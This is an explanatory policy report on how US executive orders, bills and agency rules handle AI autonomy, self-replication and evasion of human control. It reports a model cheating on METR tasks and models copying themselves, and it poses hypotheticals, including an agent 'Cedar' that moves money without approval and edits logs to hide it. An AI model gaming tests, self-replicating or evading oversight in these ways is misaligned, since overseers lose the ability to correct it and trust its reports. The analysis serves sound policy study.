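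By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The cheating may be more informative than the time horizon estimates, because it was autonomous misbehaviour found in a test of something else.

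### Anthropic's self-replication threshold

Several developers have published safety frameworks that set out in advance which safeguards a dangerous capability requires, so that test results affect what the company does. Anthropic originally treated self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3, its second-strictest set of protections, according to the website Live in the Future. By late 2024 the company had reduced it to a "checkpoint", a capability it would note but that would not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In February 2026 it removed self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds and withdrew its binding commitment to halt development if safety measures fell behind.

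There is a reasonable case for the demotion. Good scores on simplified tasks don't establish that a model could replicate in the real world, so a company that added costly protections after each one would often be responding to weak evidence. ASL-3 was also an odd fit for self-replication, since Live in the Future describes it as a tier for capabilities that could enable catastrophic misuse.

The argument for a firm trigger comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that once a model can spread and support itself, it becomes much harder to put limits on what it could do, because evaluators would have to consider thousands or millions of copies running for years. A company that waits for proof of that ability in the wild will get it too late. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic dropped the threshold only three months before Palisade published its 81% result for Claude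 Opus 4.6.

### The models of 2026

Outside testing of Anthropic's newest models has focused on whether they can automate AI research and development, a different kind of autonomy from self-replication. A model that could do the work of its developer's researchers might lead to more capable models sooner, including ones better at replicating, without leaving the company's servers.

METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR nonetheless thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success.

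In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. Its assessment of Mythos 5.2, published in November and again based partly on information from Anthropic, found that the model was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

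These assessments are less independent than the 2023 tests because much of the evidence comes from the company whose model is being examined, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before it went into the system card. METR disclosed both facts, took no payment and approved the final wording. A practical reason for relying on company evidence is that when a model completes nearly every task outsiders can devise, records of how it performs inside the company may be better evidence than another test.

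*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale, as models' abilities grow fast and become harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They remain stronger on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on tasks that require judgment. Even so, a separate METR study that month found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

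METR has also begun to look at propensity. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the review found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both "the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. An agent already working inside a company may not need to rent servers or pass a bank's identity check, so it could fail parts of *RepliBench* and still start a rogue deployment. Real incidents have also begun to provide evidence about what agents do unasked. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), given by METR's president that September, covers such incidents.

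## The 2023 executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model

A government that wants to impose duties on AI developers has to define which models those duties cover. Section 3(k) of Biden's 2023 executive order does this by creating the term "dual-use foundation model". Its three examples of danger are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyberattacks and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or obscuring what is happening. The third example, referred to here as the human-control clause, brings loss of control into the definition but doesn't specify who would be evading control.

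### Five conditions

Under the text in the Federal Register, a model must meet five conditions at once:

- Its developer trained it on "broad data". The order leaves the phrase undefined, but text from across the web plainly counts and a collection of chest X-rays plainly does not.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", a way of training in which the data supplies the right answers. For example, a language model predicts the next word of a sentence, and the training software compares the guess with the actual word.
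- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Llama and Qwen models that Pan and colleagues reported could copy themselves had about 70 billion, so they were big enough.
- People can apply it "across a wide range of contexts".
- It performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

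The conditions on training, size and breadth describe large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on the most capable models, had already quoted a similar definition of a foundation model that July, though without a minimum size.

These conditions leave out dangerous models that are small or specialised. The white paper describes a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. This showed how AI might help with weapons design, but section 3(k) would not have covered the system because it did only one kind of work. The order covers some specialised biology models through a separate computing threshold for reporting.

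The condition on dangerous tasks is the hardest to apply, since the order gives no measure of "high levels of performance" or "serious risk". Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting such capabilities to the government, independently called existing definitions too vague. The proposal warns that vague definitions could lead some companies to flood officials with reports to avoid liability, and others to hold back reports that might fall outside legal protections.

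Under the definition's last sentence, a model qualifies even if it has safeguards to stop users "taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", so a developer can't take a model out of the category by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre explained the related phrase about easy modification in CNAS's annotated edition of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). He wrote that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can change it and can easily remove its refusals.

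The definition introduces the three dangers with the words "such as by", so they are examples rather than a complete list. A model that could help someone crash the stock market might qualify as a risk to national economic security, although no example mentions markets. A model that could replicate itself might qualify too. A developer's lawyer could argue that general words take their meaning from the examples beside them, so a new danger has to resemble the listed ones. But that argument wouldn't exclude much, because the examples are as different from each other as nerve gas and deception.

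### The three examples side by side

| Example | How a task poses the risk | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | It substantially lowers the barrier to designing, making, acquiring or using them | "Non-experts" |
| Cyberattacks | It enables powerful attacks on many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | No one named, though "enabling" implies an attacker |
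| Human-control clause | It permits evasion of human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | No one named |

The weapons example plainly concerns misuse. The cyber example is most naturally read the same way, although an agent that breaks into a network without being asked to is also carrying out a cyberattack. The human-control clause mentions neither a person misusing the model nor any resulting damage, such as a death or a power cut. The order apparently treats escaping control as a serious risk in its own right.

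### Who evades whom

The model itself could be the one evading oversight. For example, an AI agent looking after a company's servers might switch off the logging, copy files it had no permission to access, and report that nothing unusual happened. A person could also use the model to evade oversight, such as a trader who has it write paperwork that hides forbidden trades from the bank's compliance staff.

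Two features of the text favour the trader. People usually permit someone else to do something, so "permitting the evasion" suggests helping another party. The sentence on safeguards also implies that the dangerous capabilities are ones that users exploit.

But "human control" would be an odd name for what the trader escapes. The bank's compliance staff are human, as is almost everyone criminals hide from. The word "human" adds information only if the thing being controlled is not human.

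The July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues also supports the reading that the model is what evades control. They listed four capabilities that might make a model dangerous: letting a non-expert create biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". They explain in a footnote that control could become extremely difficult if future systems developed both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. The order keeps the list in the same sequence but omits disinformation and broadens the weapons entry.

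The order's drafters had very probably seen this list or something derived from it. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and two lawyers from the firm Akin Gump, so it was not obscure. However, no one involved in the drafting seems to have publicly confirmed a link or explained why "evading" became "permitting the evasion of". The reason may be grammatical, since the white paper describes a model evading control but section 3(k) describes "tasks" that pose a risk, and a task can't evade control.

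Few commentators have discussed the ambiguity. Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" and wrote that the best models showed early signs of abilities that future systems could have. He did not discuss whether the user or the model would evade control. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which argues for regulating agents according to their autonomy, quotes the definition without its weapons and cyber examples. It also discusses a state bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It assumes that the model is the one evading control.

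*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends a longer list that would largely remove the problem. The list would include deception alongside persuasion and manipulation under "social engineering", and would have a separate entry on model autonomy covering long-term planning, situational awareness and self-replication. Developers might also report a model's worrying propensity to cause extreme harm. According to the proposal, no agency was clearly responsible for the risks of autonomy or deception, so there might have been no agency to handle even a well-understood report.

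The case for including the model's own deception is stronger, but the wording is broad enough to cover the trader too, so a careful evaluator would test for both.

### Three invented models

Suppose that three companies each train a broad, self-supervised language model with 100 billion parameters. Only the condition on dangerous tasks remains in question.

Alder is strong at biology. In a trial, people without laboratory training use it to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and specialists judge most of the plans workable. A comparison group with only a search engine produces no workable plans. Alder qualifies as a dual-use foundation model, and it would still qualify if its public version refused every such question. It is unclear how much help counts as "substantially" lowering the barrier, since a good plan doesn't provide a laboratory or the practical skill to carry it out.

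Birch finds unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and writes programs that exploit them. It qualifies even if its developer sells it only to firms repairing their own software, because section 3(k) makes no exception for defensive use. If Birch could break into only one outdated brand of router, it would probably not meet the "wide range of potential targets" requirement in the cyber example. The government would then have to rely on the definition's general wording about serious risk.

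Cedar is weak at both. Testers tell it to reconcile a company's accounts and to get a manager's approval before moving any money. In four runs out of 100, it moves money without approval and edits the log so that the manager won't notice.

If the human-control clause covers only models that help people evade control, this test doesn't show that Cedar meets it, because Cedar wasn't helping anyone. If the clause covers a model's own evasion, editing the log is the right kind of conduct, but Cedar still may not qualify. The definition depends on "high levels of performance", which concerns capability, while the test mostly measured propensity. A model that deceives skillfully but only when asked therefore fits the definition better than one that lies often but badly. The testers could measure Cedar's capability by instructing it to hide transfers and counting how often experienced auditors miss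 them.

Even if Cedar were good at evading human control, it might not pose a serious enough risk to meet the definition. The order treats evasion of control as one way for a task to be dangerous, which suggests that evasion alone is enough. But an official could reasonably exclude a model that can do little beyond bookkeeping, because it may not threaten national security however well it evades control. In practice, no company had to argue this with the government, because the order's reporting duties depended on computing power.

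### Red-teaming and the rest of the order

Elsewhere the order concentrates on familiar kinds of misuse. Section 2(a) names biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers" among the most pressing security risks. Section 4.1 instructs the Commerce Department to start developing benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples. Section 4.4 deals with people misusing AI to develop CBRN weapons. None of these passages mentions evasion of control, although section 2(a) does say that testing is meant to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended", which a misaligned system would not do.

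Section 3(d)'definition of AI red-teaming more easily covers autonomous misbehaviour. It defines the term as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Dedicated teams usually do the testing, using adversarial methods. The flaws they might find include harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks associated with misuse.

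The definition of red-teaming lists behaviour and misuse separately, so testers can record what a system did without first deciding whether a user was to blame. Cedar's edited log is an undesirable behaviour even if it fooled nobody. Red-teaming also covers whole AI systems, which the order defines to include any software or tool that uses AI. A tester can therefore examine an agent together with its passwords and its access to a company's bank account, whereas section 3(k) covers only the underlying model.

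Section 3(d) is only a definition and doesn't require anyone to look for the flaws it lists. The order's interim list of test results for companies to report included self-replication but not deception.

### Where the clause went next

In May 2024, members of the House borrowed from section 3(k) in the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill that would have let the president control exports of powerful AI systems. The bill kept the three examples and the rule on safeguards but dropped the conditions on training data, size and breadth, so a small specialised model could have qualified. It also covered systems that resembled models in which dangerous capabilities had "emerged unexpectedly", a sensible addition if developers may discover deception late. Commerce would have had a year to replace this definition, with no duty to keep the human-control clause. The bill never became law.

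On 9 September 2024 the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), aimed at foreign customers who use the cloud to reach American technology that export controls stop them from buying. Two days later Commerce published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The regulatory text repeated the order's definitions of a dual-use foundation model and of red-teaming. The preamble, which explained Commerce's reasons, quoted the main definition but omitted the three examples that follow it.

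The remote-access bill did not become law, and its supporters tried again in the next Congress. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), introduced in April, left out the earlier bill's examples of danger. Senators restored them in reworded form in their own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that December. The House then passed an amended version of its bill on 12 January 2026, still without the examples.

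| Date | Document | Wording on human control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", by the same means |
| May 2024 | ENFORCE Act | Same as the order |
| September 2024 | Remote access bill, House | "permit the evasion of human control or oversight of automated systems" |
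| September 2024 | Commerce's proposed rule | Same as the order |
| April 2025 | Remote access bill, House | None |
| December 2025 | Remote access bill, Senate | "evades human control or oversight of automated systems" |
| January 2026 | Remote access bill, House | None |

The phrase "of automated systems" fits the trader poorly, because he is escaping oversight of himself. It could still cover a company that uses a model to hide the activity of its other AI systems from inspectors. The Senate wording goes further, because in it the model itself does the evading. It is clearer than the order's wording but also narrower, because it describes a model that "evades" control, while the 2024 House bill covered one that "could" permit evasion.

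The bill's supporters described it in the same way. Senator McCormick's office (2025) summarised the clause as covering "systems that evade human oversight". Representative Baumgartner used the same phrase in the House debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The text before the House no longer contained the clause, so he seems to have been describing the Senate bill. Under the House text, the Secretary of Commerce determines which uses could pose a serious risk, and could therefore include deceptive models or leave them out. Congress had apparently enacted neither version by 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed both in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

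The Biden administration itself did not always keep the clause. The order separately told Commerce to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed this rule for Commerce. Its definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, covered models that could aid or automate such activity, for example through social engineering or vulnerability discovery. A deceptive model would count if its deception was useful to a hacker.

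In January 2025 the administration issued its AI diffusion rule, on the spread of American AI technology abroad. The White House statement quoted by Doyle (2025) listed weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance as risks of AI "in the wrong hands", a phrase that hardly covers a model acting on its own.

Trump revoked the order a week later, and in June 2026 the executive branch adopted the category of covered frontier model, which depends on cyber capabilities. Some members of Congress have meanwhile returned to deception, using new wording. S. 4656, a 2026 Senate bill, lists evasion of safeguards and "deceptive behavior" as concerning model behaviour. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary decide when a dangerous model warrants emergency intervention. The triggering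 events include a model's attempts at concealment, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, from Representative Lieu's office. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems that interfere with shutdown instructions or evade monitoring. These phrases describe conduct rather than high performance at a task, so it is much easier to argue that they cover Cedar's edited log.

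## What developers had to report to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. Section 3(k) defined dual-use foundation models but imposed no duties on their developers. Under section 4.2, a developer could have had to tell the government what it knew about its model's potential for self-replication.

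### Who had to report, and what

The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, which the order cites as a whole. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the legal powers a government might use over AI, identified section 705, the power to demand information, as the main provision. The stated purpose of the reporting was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

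Developers had to report on three matters, and to keep reporting:

- their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", such as a foreign intelligence service trying to slip doctored text into the training data
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cyber protections around them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as training a model to refuse certain requests

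Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

### The interim list of red-team subjects

The order's drafters intended the red-team reports to follow guidance that NIST had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include their results on four subjects:

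- lowering the barrier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software to affect events, whether in the physical world or a virtual one
- "the possibility for self-replication or propagation"

The list closely resembles the one in the July 2023 company pledges but omits chemical and radiological weapons and harm to society. The biological entry is plainly about misuse. The last two entries, like the self-replication line in the pledges, don't specify who is acting, so they cover autonomous misbehaviour as well as misuse. "Propagation" is new, and might include a model that spreads some other program. Palisade's agents did something like this in 2026 when they installed copies of Qwen on machines they had broken into.

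The four subjects do not include deception, although the human-control clause in the order's definition mentions it. If a red team found that a model deceived its supervisors about finishing a task, the company could argue that the result fell outside all four.

The list also covered only testing "that the company has conducted", and Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests. Suppose one company tests whether its model can set itself up on rented servers and finds that it succeeds a third of the time. That company has to report the result, while a rival that never tests an equally capable model for self-replication has no such results to report and still complies in full. Wang and colleagues later found no public evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for self-replication. If neither did, the order gave them no reason to start. It may even have given companies a small reason to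 avoid testing, since they would have to report a bad result to the government.

Section 4.2 required only reports of testing, but Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that Biden had used the Act "to require AI model testing".

### The computing thresholds

A company can't know before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks, so the order based the reporting threshold on the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

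Engineers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a language model as

6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Threshold | Reportable? |
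|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes, just |
| Smaller general model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| Biology model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes |

The smaller general model comes to about one sixteenth of the threshold and is about the size of the Llama and Qwen models that Pan and colleagues reported could copy themselves. Whether or not that result holds up, a developer could have trained a model of that size and seen it copy itself in a test without having to report to the Commerce Department.

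The trillion-parameter model is so close to the reporting threshold that whether it crosses depends on how operations are counted. Chips often carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single step, which Commerce later proposed that companies count as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have put the model at 5.1 × 10^25 operations and concluded that it had nothing to report.

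For clusters, the order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and linked by a fast network. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training would take longer because it runs below the theoretical maximum.

The order set a separate, lower compute threshold for biology models but none for autonomous models, because an official can recognise a biology model by its training data, while a model that works well as an agent may have learned from much the same text and code as any other language model. An agent's abilities also depend on its scaffolding, which adds nothing to its training compute. A threshold based on autonomy evaluation results would have matched the danger better, but there was no agreed test in October 2023.

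### The survey of January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first demands on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", according to a report carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description was much broader than the order, which set a threshold that few if any existing models had crossed.

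The White House announced in a fact sheet on 29 January that the government was using the Act to compel developers to report information, especially safety-test results. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). However, Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models to meet and did not require companies to report their results before releasing a model.

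Commerce did not publish the questionnaire, and LawAI found in mid-2024 that hardly any details of the new duty were public. The best clues to the questions come from *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), an October comment on Commerce's plans by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members. SIIA's requests for changes suggest that the questionnaire asked what scores models got on general benchmarks, whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and what part outside evaluators played in its decisions. SIIA also wanted the questions on dangerous capabilities to specify "the right unwanted model behaviors". The questionnaire may therefore have asked about autonomous misbehaviour, but SIIA did not list the behaviours it had in mind.

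The Commerce Department said in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of red-team results, training plans and large clusters. It did not name the companies or describe any result. None of the reports seems to have become public, and section 705 forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company reported a self-replication test, and have only what companies such as Anthropic chose to publish themselves.

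### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to make the one-off survey, which it now called a pilot, a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register, a company would email the Bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would then have 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

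The Bureau left biology models to a separate survey. It also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and noted that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the order's minimum, so the rule mostly concerned the next generation of models.

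The questions would have to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth, any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Bureau attributed all four to section 4.2 in its explanation, but that section does not include the fourth.

The proposal handled autonomy awkwardly. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model kept the human-control clause, but the required questions included no list of red-team subjects. Self-replication appeared only in the preamble, in a paragraph about foreign adversaries and non-state actors using models to threaten national defence. The Bureau had in effect treated a model's ability to copy itself as a form of misuse. Self-replication would have fit better in the paragraph warning that military and other products containing these models might "operate in unpredictable or unreliable ways" and cause fatal accidents.

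Officials could still have asked about autonomous misbehaviour, because the rule's definition of red-teaming included "undesirable system behaviors" and the fourth subject was broad enough to cover almost anything. Whether they asked would have depended on who wrote the questionnaire that quarter. The public announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gave no sign that they intended to. Its examples of dangerous capabilities involved cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and it mentioned limiting misuse by adversaries.

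### Too much reporting, or too little

Industry groups objected mainly to the workload. The Bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among 15 companies, the most expected, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the true figure would be higher because each report would need staff from computing, modelling, red-teaming, business and legal teams. The Chamber treated 333 hours as the Bureau's maximum, but it is an average that would rise if there were fewer companies. Five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

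The Chamber wanted annual reports. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) would have accepted two a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions and for a list of activities that didn't count as training, because the definition covered any process by which a model learns from data. Under that definition, a company might have wondered whether to add months of later fine-tuning to the original training run.

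The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), however, supported quarterly reports and called their cost minimal compared with that of building large models. On cost alone, the Center had the better argument, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations can also afford a few people to report on them, even if the Bureau's estimate was several times too low.

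Almost everyone agreed that email was a poor way to send the government such sensitive information. SIIA pointed out that emailing a password separately from an encrypted file gives no protection once an intruder has access to the inbox. The Center suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The industry groups wanted a guarantee that journalists and competitors couldn't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests.

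SIIA also pointed out that companies put many safeguards in the application around a model, so questions about the model alone would miss them. For example, a developer might prevent an agent from making unauthorised payments by never giving it the bank password, without changing the model. But officials would learn little from a report on that application about what the same model might do for a customer who did hand over the password.

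Safety groups thought the proposal required too little. Palisade Research wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop dangerous capabilities, and gave evasion of human control as one of three examples. These forecasts would have covered deception, which was otherwise missing from the reports. Palisade also proposed that companies report sudden, dangerous improvements within five days instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

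Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including results that testers had set aside as anomalies. Raw data would be especially useful for detecting autonomous misbehaviour, which may be rare. An agent that doctors a log in four runs out of 100 can still have an excellent average score. Chaudhry also wanted companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within a week, but he defined these as unexpected dual-use capabilities. That definition would cover a model that suddenly learned to write exploits, but might not cover one that used a long-known skill without permission.

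Both groups also wanted a way for employees to tell the Bureau directly if their company's report was misleading. Without one, officials would have relied almost entirely on the companies' own summaries of tests that the companies had chosen and run.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Some critics thought the government had no right to require the reports. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by March 2024 members of the House oversight committee were divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. Opponents argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI called both arguments legally dubious. The first also does not apply, because section 4.2 of the order restricted nothing. Section 705 of the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support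 national defence.

LawAI was less comfortable with how the government used this power. Earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. The Bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had said that peacetime collection of industrial data under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark isn't legally binding, but it suggests how unusual the order was.

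In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) made the fullest case against the order. She argued that presidents had properly used the Act for tangible needs such as minerals, an oil pipeline and vaccines, and that AI was not in short supply. She also expected the order to face trouble in court. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court had required a clear connection between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine also makes judges reluctant to find powers of great economic or political importance in broad statutory language.

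Her argument is weakest on what the reports were for. She took aims such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content from the order's opening sections and applied them to the reporting duty, although section 4.2 states its own purpose, which mentions national defence. By then the Bureau had also explained in detail why defence required the reports. It said that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable enough for such products. Collecting this information looks much like an industry study, though one that continues for unusually long.

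This rationale also supports asking developers about autonomous misbehaviour, perhaps more directly than it supports asking about biological weapons. A military buyer would clearly want to know whether an agent exceeds its instructions, while a model's ability to help a terrorist grow a virus has little to do with how well it works in an aircraft.

Mehra's own proposal was for a lawful order that addressed specific threats from foreign adversaries, for example by requiring developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. It would probably have left out autonomy, because no adversary is behind an agent that misbehaves without being told to.

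In 2026 Ball and Frazier doubted that the Act could support compulsory vetting, which would require companies to give the government access to a model before release. Vetting demands more than answering questions about a model, so the reporting duty could have been lawful even if Ball and Frazier are right. No court appears to have decided whether it was. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have ended most of the argument, but Congress did not.

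The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. Commerce could still have sent developers another survey under Section 705, which did not depend on the order.

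## What federal agencies wrote about misuse and autonomy under the order

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order tied developers' red-team reports to guidance that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had yet to write. Section 4.1 specified what NIST should write, and nearby sections assigned related work to the Energy Department, Homeland Security and others. The agencies produced mostly voluntary guidance on misuse. They addressed autonomous misbehaviour in a few phrases, and NIST deleted the clearest of these within three months.

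### What each agency had to do

The order, as published in the Federal Register, directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". These areas were only examples, so the benchmarks could also cover other capabilities, including self-replication. NIST also had to produce guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models". The definition of those models contains the human-control clause, so the guidelines could have covered evasion of control.

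The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether AI outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. That list was a minimum, so the department could have added autonomy. The tools also had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, meaning models somewhat better than those that existed.

Section 4.4 of the order covers only CBRN weapons. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make them, and had to advise the president on regulating the models concerned. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The White House science office had to set up a scheme to screen synthetic DNA orders, and agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require grant recipients to buy from participating suppliers. The order had no separate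 section on evasion of control and gave no agency a deadline for dealing with it.

Section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, comes closer. Agencies had to assess every year how AI might expose systems such as power grids to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks". A critical failure can happen without an attacker, so the assessment should cover an AI system that shuts the wrong valve at a water plant. Homeland Security then had to work NIST's general framework for AI risk into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and White House officials had to coordinate steps to make suitable parts compulsory. Gaps in NIST's framework could therefore end up in binding rules.

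Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), studied models whose weights anyone can download. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, quoted the NTIA report in defence of such models. NTIA had found that they let more people take part in AI research, reduce the dominance of a few large developers and let users avoid sharing data with third parties. NTIA also acknowledged possible "harms and risks to national security". Open weights also matter for loss of control, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

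NIST wrote two guides, AI 600-1 on the risks of generative AI and AI 800-1 on the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

| Document | Date | Wording that could cover autonomous behaviour | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, CBRN assignment | October 2023 | None; concerns AI "being misused" | None on autonomy |
| Order, infrastructure assignment | October 2023 | "critical failures" | Yearly assessments; guidelines for operators |
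| AI 600-1, draft | April 2024 | "misalignment"; "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | A general measure on deactivating systems |
| AI 600-1, final | July 2024 | None in the list of risks | Possible additions in later revisions |
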